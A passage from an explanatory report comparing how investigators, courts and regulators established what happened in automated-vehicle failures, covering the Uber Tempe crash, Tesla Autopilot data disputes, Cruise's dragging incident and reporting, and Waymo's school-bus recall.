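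A camera facing into the car recorded the operator's eyes. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the three minutes before the impact, she looked there 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and raised her eyes with about one second left. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

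The video did not show what the operator was looking at, and the NTSB relied partly on evidence from the police investigation. She told the NTSB that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators note unusual events. But the tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and the camera had filmed her putting a phone in the console before the drive. Police obtained records from streaming companies, which showed that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip.

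Video from a second, forward-facing camera could have misled investigators. It shows Herzberg coming out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB staff who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggested.

The inward camera footage also counted against Uber, because the company could already use such videos to catch distracted operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers seldom watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one about five months before the crash so that it could run more cars.

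### The stated cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- its ineffective oversight of operators
- its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails
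- Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing

The NTSB attributed the first three to Uber's poor safety culture. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in the field. In its statement of cause, the NTSB does not mention the misclassification, the discarded history or the suppressed braking. It also calls Herzberg "impaired" without qualification, although it found only that drugs were "possibly" the reason for her unsafe crossing.

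The criminal case was separate from the NTSB investigation. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In August 2020, nine months after the NTSB adopted its report, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). Because of the plea and the settlement, neither case went to trial, where lawyers could have questioned Uber's engineers in public.

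The Uber operator's case could discourage other operators from speaking to safety investigators. She gave the NTSB an interview, the NTSB published evidence contradicting her account, and prosecutors later charged her with a crime. The law that keeps NTSB reports out of court applies to civil suits for damages, not criminal cases.

### The same crash under different methods

Researchers have analysed the crash with methods that look beyond its immediate cause. In an AcciMap, devised by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, the analyst draws a chart with government at the top and equipment at the bottom, then links decisions at each level to their effects below. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) used expert judgement to compare eight accident-analysis methods on the Tempe crash. It recommended the AcciMap for road collisions, together with a chart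 of the people and organisations involved. The RAC Foundation published its version eight months before the NTSB's final report, when much of the evidence about Uber's management was not yet public.

Stanton and Salmon write in *Actor Map and AcciMap* that the approach moves attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider system. Because the method is designed to do this, an AcciMap full of organisational causes is weak evidence that those causes mattered most. The method is useful because it prompts analysts to look for facts that a narrower inquiry would overlook. For instance, the central reservation next to the crash site had a decorative brick surface that looked like a footpath, beside signs forbidding pedestrians to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB described all this but did not list the road's design as a contributing factor.

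Using Leveson's model of safety as control, an analyst would examine the information each level received from the one below. In this case, each level had the power to act but lacked the information to do so in time. The operator could brake, but the car did not alert her when the software detected a hazard and delayed braking. Her managers could dismiss her, but they rarely watched the videos. Arizona could suspend the tests, as it did eight days after the crash, but it did not require an application or safety plan from companies that kept a person in the car.

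Macrae studied 18 NTSB documents, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He sorted the causes into five groups, which were structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural (SOTEC). The one-second suppression of braking was a structural risk because it let a small problem grow, an organisational one because the operator got no alert, and a technological one because it weakened the car's response to hazards. Macrae also links it to a cultural risk, the pressure on Uber's self-driving division to prove itself.

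That last link comes from press reports, which contain the most important material missing from the NTSB's account. According to these reports, Uber set an internal target in November 2017 of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking a few days later. At the time, the division's leaders wanted to impress a new chief executive who was considering closing it. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid false alarms, which is compatible with this but doesn't explain why smooth rides had become so urgent. The reports also described serious near misses that nobody reviewed for days, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. Many of the reports drew on several people inside the company, and some reproduced internal emails. Macrae nevertheless calls some of the reporting contested and his framework provisional.

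SOTEC gives investigators a good list of places to look, but it has no way of ranking what they find and can count one design decision several times. It also can't make up for missing evidence. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, points out that such studies use the official report as their main input, so they are limited by what the official investigators could obtain. Macrae got around this partly because employees had talked to reporters.

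### Whether one person was the cause

The NTSB's finding that the operator caused the crash is open to an obvious objection, since so much of its evidence concerns Uber. The finding depends on whether an attentive operator would have prevented the crash. The NTSB thought that she would have had two to four seconds to react. Its lower figure assumes that she could first have noticed Herzberg when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. This figure seems cautious, because the NTSB apparently subtracted the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time left, although a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. With that correction, she had about 2.6 seconds.

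Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, disputes a similar conclusion by the Tempe police. He argues that their visibility test was misguided, that they misunderstood the research on reaction times, and that they wrongly applied data on ordinary drivers to someone supervising a self-driving car. The last point also weakens the NTSB's estimate. A supervisor has to notice the pedestrian and then realise that the car is not going to brake, so she probably takes longer to react than an ordinary driver. Even so, an attentive operator could have seen Herzberg well before the software recognised an emergency, and slowing the car slightly might have been enough, so the operator's inattention was very probably a cause.

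The operator's distraction was also predictable. The NTSB calls it "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cites decades of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber knew that other operators used their phones, yet it removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and designed its own software to rely on the remaining operator in an emergency. After the crash, Uber took nine months to resolve the radar conflict, restore the second operator and install a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

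The organisation therefore belongs in the statement of cause alongside the operator. ICAO's definition of causes would allow this, since it covers conditions as well as acts. The NTSB applied the same reasoning in its six recommendations. It addressed two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, one to Uber and none to operators. Three of the six call for safeguards against inattentive operators.

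## Tesla driver-assistance crashes: when the maker holds the record

Uber's test car carried far more recording equipment than a normal car, and Uber gave the NTSB the data. Investigators often have less access to data from cars sold to the public, because the most useful records are on the manufacturer's servers or in a format that only the manufacturer can read. The best-documented disputes over such records concern Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering within a lane with cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Autopilot only partly automates driving, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. After a crash, investigators need to know whether Autopilot was on, what it detected, and what it and the driver each did.

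### What a car records

| Record | What it holds | Who can read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator and brake use in the last seconds before a crash, seat belts and airbags, and in many cars steering | Anyone with lawful access to the car and a commercial tool | Usually, whether driver assistance was on and what it detected |
| The maker's own logs and video | Whatever the maker chooses, which in a Tesla includes Autopilot's status and camera images | Usually only the maker | No common format or minimum content |
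| Data storage system for automated driving | When the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Those whom national law allows, through a standard interface | Video, speed and what the system detected |

The event data recorder is normally in the unit that controls the airbags. American rules do not require one, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, found that 99.6 per cent of new light vehicles had one by model year 2017. If a maker fits a recorder, the device must record at least 15 data items, and the maker must ensure that a tool for retrieving them is on sale. In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the pre-crash recording in future cars from five seconds to 20, but added no requirements about driver assistance.

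The data storage system comes from United Nations Regulation 157, which dates from 2020 and covers cars that drive themselves in lane while the driver attends to something else. Investigators can use its records to establish whether the driver or the driving system was in control, but not why the driving system made a bad decision. The regulation does not cover partial automation such as Autopilot, and the United States does not apply it.

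*Requirements for the Next-Generation Autonomous Vehicle Ecosystem*, by Sahawneh, Alnaser and colleagues, proposes a much fuller recorder for automated cars. It would store the raw sensor data, all radio messages to and from the car, the software's model of the objects around it, and which of those objects it judged a threat. An investigator could then distinguish a broken sensor from a recognition error. The car would also copy all this to the cloud, and police at the scene would have instant access, which would give them a great deal of video of uninvolved people.

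The NTSB has needed Tesla's own logs since its first Autopilot investigation, into a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. That car had no event data recorder that met the federal standard, and no commercial tool could read its data, so investigators had to rely on Tesla to convert the data into usable units, according to Electronic Design. After a fatal 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, Tesla connected to the wrecked car over Wi-Fi and gave the NTSB the recorder report, driving logs and video.

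### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It entered the wedge of paved road between the main lanes and a left-hand exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver, Walter Huang, 38, died in hospital. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), relies heavily on the Carlog, a running record that Tesla kept on a memory card in the car.

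| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to barrier (feet) | Distance to car ahead (feet) | Steering wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 65.7 | 938 | 84 | 1.3° left |
| 5.9 | 64.1 | 560 | 82 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 466 | 80 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | 375 | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | 190 | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 92 | None detected | 3.8° left |
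| 0 | 70.8 | 0 | | |

Autopilot steered towards the wedge 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later it no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph Huang had set. He neither braked nor steered away, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. The car's collision warning and automatic braking did not activate, because Tesla had not designed them to detect this kind of barrier.

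Other records filled some of the Carlog's gaps. The event data recorder supplied the impact speed. A dashcam in an oncoming car showed the vehicle ahead of Huang staying in its lane while his car travelled through the wedge. This footage gave investigators a check that did not depend on Tesla.

The NTSB blamed limitations in the vision software for the steering error. The Carlog data it lists cover the car's movement, the gap to the car ahead and the status of Autopilot's features, but not how the software interpreted the lane markings. An investigator would need that information to explain the error in detail. Tesla had released a new software version nine days before the crash, partly to improve recognition of faded markings, but 13 attempts to install it on Huang's car failed. An investigator can't tell from the Carlog whether the new version would have kept the car in its lane.

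Unlike in Tempe, the NTSB listed the software's error as part of the probable cause, along with Huang's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. Another car had wrecked the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the NTSB found that Huang would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

Tesla began as a party to the investigation, which obliged it not to comment publicly on the findings. But it made public statements, including that Huang's hands had been off the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash. The data did not establish this, because the sensor measures only turning force, and the NTSB notes that a driver can rest his hands on the wheel without registering any.

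When the NTSB first complained, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the agency "an advisory body" and promised to keep releasing critical crash data immediately (Fortune, 2018). On 6 April he told the NTSB's chairman that Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation. A few days later, after Huang's family had hired lawyers, Tesla issued a statement blaming him. In a letter, the chairman called the statement incomplete and speculative and confirmed that the agency had revoked Tesla's party status on 11 April (NTSB, 2018).

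Tesla gave a different account, according to *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018). It said it had withdrawn because the agreement would have barred it from releasing information for more than a year, and that this silence was bad for public safety. The NTSB did take 23 months to adopt its report. But Tesla had published its own interpretation of data that outsiders could not check, and it had an interest in blaming the driver.

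Losing party status did Tesla little harm. The company could now comment freely, and its lawyers continued to answer the NTSB's technical questions. When investigators asked for any studies of how drivers used Autopilot, Tesla's counsel replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits". Tesla held a large collection of driving data that it could have used to answer the question. NHTSA also had not completed a review of that data before it closed its own Autopilot investigation in 2017.

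### The data standard that regulators have not set

After Williston, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation in 2017 to define the data needed to understand a crash involving automated controls. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to have new cars capture that data, to make it readily available at least to the NTSB and NHTSA, and to set a standard format for reporting it. NHTSA preferred voluntary measures until the industry agreed on what to record. The department had not replied by February 2020, when the NTSB classified both its response and NHTSA's as unacceptable.

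The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Data from the San Antonio car showed that BlueCruise was in use, and Ford was a party to that investigation, according to the NTSB. The records from the two crashes did not show any braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and it listed alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues.

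In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB said that no federal rule requires driver-assistance systems to record data, and that manufacturers are not sufficiently aware of crashes they have to report. The first problem contributes to the second because, as KVIA reported, makers often can't properly report a crash if the car did not record what its driver assistance was doing. The quality of the reports NHTSA receives under its crash-reporting order therefore depends on the makers' own records. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise".

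Even if regulators adopted the NTSB's 2017 proposal in full, crash victims might still have to sue to get the data, because the proposal's minimum list of those entitled to it includes only two federal agencies.

### The missing data in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction. His car went straight through it at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Her estate sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022.

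After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer bundles video and other data into what the company calls a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. In this case, it did so within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). The computer then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla can use a snapshot to produce an "augmented video", which overlays the camera images with what the software detected and planned.

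*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the dispute over this snapshot. In May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla said it had found the forward-facing video and some logs but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024 it repeated in court that it had no more data.

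Three months later, the plaintiffs obtained the car's two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical adviser, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected. When a computer marks a file for deletion, it usually leaves the contents in place until it needs the space. Starting up the Autopilot computer, and perhaps triggering a software update, could therefore have overwritten the snapshot.

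The two sides agreed on terms for examining the computers in October 2024. Greentheonly worked from a forensic copy, which preserves the stored data, including deleted files, without running the machine. Within minutes he found the snapshot's data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. He used the data to make an augmented video. Tesla later admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

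The police had missed an earlier opportunity. About two months after the crash, an investigator took both computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician downloaded some files and told him they were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had been running.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to destroy it. A Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said it would never have hidden evidence that helped its case. Judge Beth Bloom found negligence, but not enough evidence that Tesla had acted on purpose. In April 2025 she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing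 the data, but refused to enter judgment against the company or treat the alleged defect as proved. New European product-liability rules allow courts to presume a defect when a maker withholds evidence.

Her finding deserves more weight than Electrek's account of a years-long deception, because she reviewed both sides' evidence. But a negligent search can block an inquiry as effectively as a dishonest one. The plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot, and they recovered it only because the police had kept the computers for five years.

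### What the data showed and what the jury decided

In the augmented video, the software detected the parked SUV from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car was then about 1.9 seconds from the SUV and 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian when it detected each one. The software also planned a path straight through the SUV. Tesla argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

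Both readings can be right, because an attentive driver could have seen the warning signs and reflectors from farther away. Logs that Tesla produced late may matter more for judging the car. The plaintiffs said the logs showed that the radar detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 160 feet to stop, so reliable detection at 350 feet would have left time for a useful warning. According to Expert Institute, McGee had also pressed the accelerator, which disabled the cruise control's braking.

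In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It assessed the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

A verdict is weaker evidence of cause than a safety investigation's findings, because jurors decide legal responsibility and can punish a company's conduct. The jurors in this trial also heard about the missing data, which Tesla called an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the missing data had probably influenced the verdict considerably.

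Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. On 9 July, business groups and three state attorneys general filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of the business groups, says they object to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, argues that excessive punitive damages deter innovation, according to Electrek. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

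### Whether makers should control the data

Carmakers have three plausible reasons for restricting access: trade secrets, privacy and the risk that outsiders will misread the data.

Detailed logs can reveal how a system works, which competitors would like to know. This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to withhold logs from investigators and courts, which can restrict who sees them. Judge Bloom's order, for example, was under seal at first. The basic facts that the NTSB wants in a standard record, such as whether the system was on and what it and the driver did, would reveal little about the design.

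Privacy matters more, because the data can include a driver's movements and video of bystanders. But the privacy at stake is theirs, not the maker's. Under a 2015 US law, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, though the law does not settle who owns the logs on a maker's servers. Tesla also weakened any privacy argument when it publicised data about the seconds before Huang's crash.

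Crash data can be misread, as the steering-wheel sensor shows, but in that case Tesla itself overstated the data. Makers can reduce the risk by documenting what each signal means. They also benefit when others can check the record. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the car had been on Autopilot. Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down. That finding is more credible from the NTSB than it would have been from Tesla.

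The best arrangement would probably give anyone with a legal claim a basic record they can read without the maker's help, and reserve the full logs for official investigators and courts. Makers would also have to preserve the data after a serious crash. At present, much depends on what happens to the wreck. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer put a wrecked car on hold until they know what happened. Bystanders such as Benavides and Angulo can't do that because they don't own the car.

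Lawsuits are a slow and expensive substitute for a right of access. In another Florida case over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Electrek, a court found that Tesla had thousands of pages of relevant documents that its own witness said were easy to find. Four days before a hearing on sanctions, the company's lawyers had instead produced about 123,000 pages that the judge called "virtually useless".

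Future plaintiffs may not be able to recover the data themselves. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the data after a similar crash. Tesla has good reason to secure its cars' computers against intruders, but this security also leaves victims dependent on Tesla to find the data.

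## Robotaxi failures at Cruise and Waymo: what regulators were told and whether the fix worked

A robotaxi company usually develops the driving software, controls the cars and runs the service, so it holds almost every record of a failure, and there is no driver on board to give a second account. Regulators can demand the records that Tesla's crash victims had to sue for, but they first have to know that something happened. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and Cruise briefed regulators the next morning without mentioning the dragging. Two years later Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, updated its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, but some cars kept doing so after the update.

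### Two failures in one crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

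Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine what the car had done and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials. In January 2024, Cruise filed the law firm's report with a California regulator and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before they collided, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. After that collision, the software lost track of her. Exponent identified three errors by the car, according to Carrier Management (2024): it failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The car therefore classed the crash as a side impact, as Fortune (2024) reported, and began to pull over.

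Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after a minor collision by moving up to 100 feet. That makes sense after a scraped door, but it was dangerous here because the car applied the rule without first locating the person it had hit.

The car stopped after 20 feet only because its software made another error. One wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and turning at a different speed from the others, which the software misidentified as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report. The car had reached 7.7 mph by then.

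It is less clear what Cruise's remote staff did. A company engineer planned to tell regulators that remote assistance had classed the crash as minor, but the chief operating officer wrote that morning that the car had moved before remote staff connected. One remote operator supported the chief operating officer's account, telling an internal interviewer that the car "was already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel learned of this operator, and of another who had seen the woman hit the bonnet, only after mass redundancies at Cruise. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

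### What Cruise showed and said

At 3:45 a.m. the same engineer worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 employees knew this before the first briefings. Cruise planned to play officials the full 45-second video and wait for questions.

The table combines the law firm's findings with Luu's timeline. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in California, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates ride services.

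| Audience | What Cruise provided | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 3 October | Full video over a poor connection | The mayor's adviser noticed the car move again, by Cruise's account, but nobody discussed the dragging |
| NHTSA, 3 October | Full video, which cut out after the impact | NHTSA saw it in the copy Cruise uploaded that afternoon |
| DMV and highway patrol, 3 October | Full video, by Cruise's account, with connection problems | The DMV said it had learned of it from another agency; Cruise uploaded the video on 13 October |
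| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3 October | Full video, played several times without problems | Officials saw it and asked questions |
| CPUC | An offer on 3 October to show the video, which Cruise said the CPUC declined | Cruise sent the video on 19 October, in reply to a formal request |
| Reporters | A 21-second clip that ended at the impact | Forbes reported it on 6 October, citing a local politician |

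In a meeting before the company spoke with NHTSA, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone raised it. Nobody did, and the team then marked the question "not discussed" in its talking points.

One exchange may have misled NHTSA. While discussing the rescue, the engineer said, or agreed, that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably explaining why the car had stayed in place for the firefighters, but officials who had not seen the end of the video could have concluded that the car had never moved with the pedestrian underneath.

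Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the first report that day did not know about the dragging, and nobody who reviewed the draft proposed adding it. Company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel, who did know. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for news of the incident and the woman's condition. One replied "unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news, and the paralegal reported that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging in its third report, a month after the crash, at GM's urging.

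### Concealment, poor communication or both

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find enough evidence that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, so its account of events inside Cruise is unusually full. However, its clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and it could not establish conclusively which video the DMV had seen.

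Exponent's independence was limited too. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) that the firm is known for working with defendants and that the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Outsiders can therefore read the list of errors but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. That November, in a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors in San Francisco, it admitted submitting a false report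 to influence NHTSA's investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December.

The admission weakens the law firm's more favorable conclusion. However, companies negotiate such agreements, and this one does not establish what any particular employee intended.

Cruise's clearest deception was of the press. Its leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. on 3 October and decided not to correct their public statement. For hours afterwards, the communications team told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, although its senior members knew this was untrue.

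The evidence on regulators is more mixed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, so it was unlikely to be trying to hide the dragging from the agency altogether. But a bad internet connection doesn't explain why nobody at Cruise said anything about the dragging, which a senior lawyer considered the biggest issue, or why two written reports left it out. Cruise probably hoped that officials would either notice the dragging themselves or not ask about it. This was poor communication, and it also concealed the most important fact.

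Viewers might have missed the dragging even with a perfect connection, because the video showed nine camera views at once and the dragging was visible in one of them. Cruise's head of global government affairs said she had not known about the dragging when she helped present the video to the mayor's office, and had not noticed it on screen. Investigators who are given a recording also need to know what to look for in it.

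Luu thinks that Cruise's behaviour was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than most large ones would have managed.

### What companies must report

Cruise filed its reports under a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

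At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They reported less serious crashes of automated cars monthly. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and the monthly reports cover only crashes likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed.

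A longer deadline can make first reports more accurate, but Cruise already had the information it left out. Its engineer had identified the dragging about six hours after the crash, and the company still omitted it a week later.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative of the crash and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. The sentence missing from Cruise's report belonged in the narrative. Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes withheld in 2025, while Waymo made its own public. Without the narrative, an outsider can learn when and where a crash happened and how bad it was, but not what the car did.

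The order also leaves out most near misses. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the company's crash report prompted NHTSA to open a defect inquiry with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The order doesn't require such a report when a robotaxi passes a school bus while children are getting off and hits nobody. NHTSA learned of that problem from the media.

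### Waymo's explanation and its recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this single incident on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency considered earlier cases likely.

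Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. By late November, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined. In an email released as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office cited the district's count when she asked Waymo about a software fix and a recall.

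Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, explains the fault in more detail than such documents often do:

1. Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses.
2. A release that most of the fleet received in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.
3. A car waiting for a school bus could now conclude that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
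4. The car then drove on to clear the way, while children might still be crossing.

Each rule was defensible on its own, but an update to one part of the software made a previously harmless feature in another part dangerous. Engineers could have tested that feature months earlier and found nothing wrong.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall therefore formally recorded a fix Waymo had already made. The company said there had been no collisions, and it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

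Waymo's filing attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. The figure is hard to compare with Austin's 19 violations, because not every violation leads to a citation and Waymo counted only citations it had linked to the fault, not any issued when a car passed a bus for some other reason.

There was already evidence that the fix was incomplete. In a letter quoted by Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but this doesn't explain the three or more incidents that Austin officials reported after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). The district also provided seven buses for a four-hour test in a car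 park, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

By late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 violations (Education Week, 2026) and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The NTSB is looking for a probable cause, whereas NHTSA has to decide whether the cars have a defect. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about one incident.

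On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. Three human-driven cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The worker replied "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed.

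On this account, the failure differs from the one in the recall filing, because the car stopped and waited, as the November update required, until a worker gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker gave that answer. The worker may have had a poor picture, too little time or a badly designed screen, and each would call for a different remedy. It is also unclear why the software needed help with flashing lights and an extended arm in clear daylight, or why it acted on a single wrong answer.

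Investigators would need to see what the worker saw. NHTSA had already demanded such evidence in December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to hand over:

- video from the car, starting at least 30 seconds before each violation and ending at least 30 seconds after it
- video of any remote assistance
- a synchronised display of the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users
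- a brief explanation of the software's decision in each case

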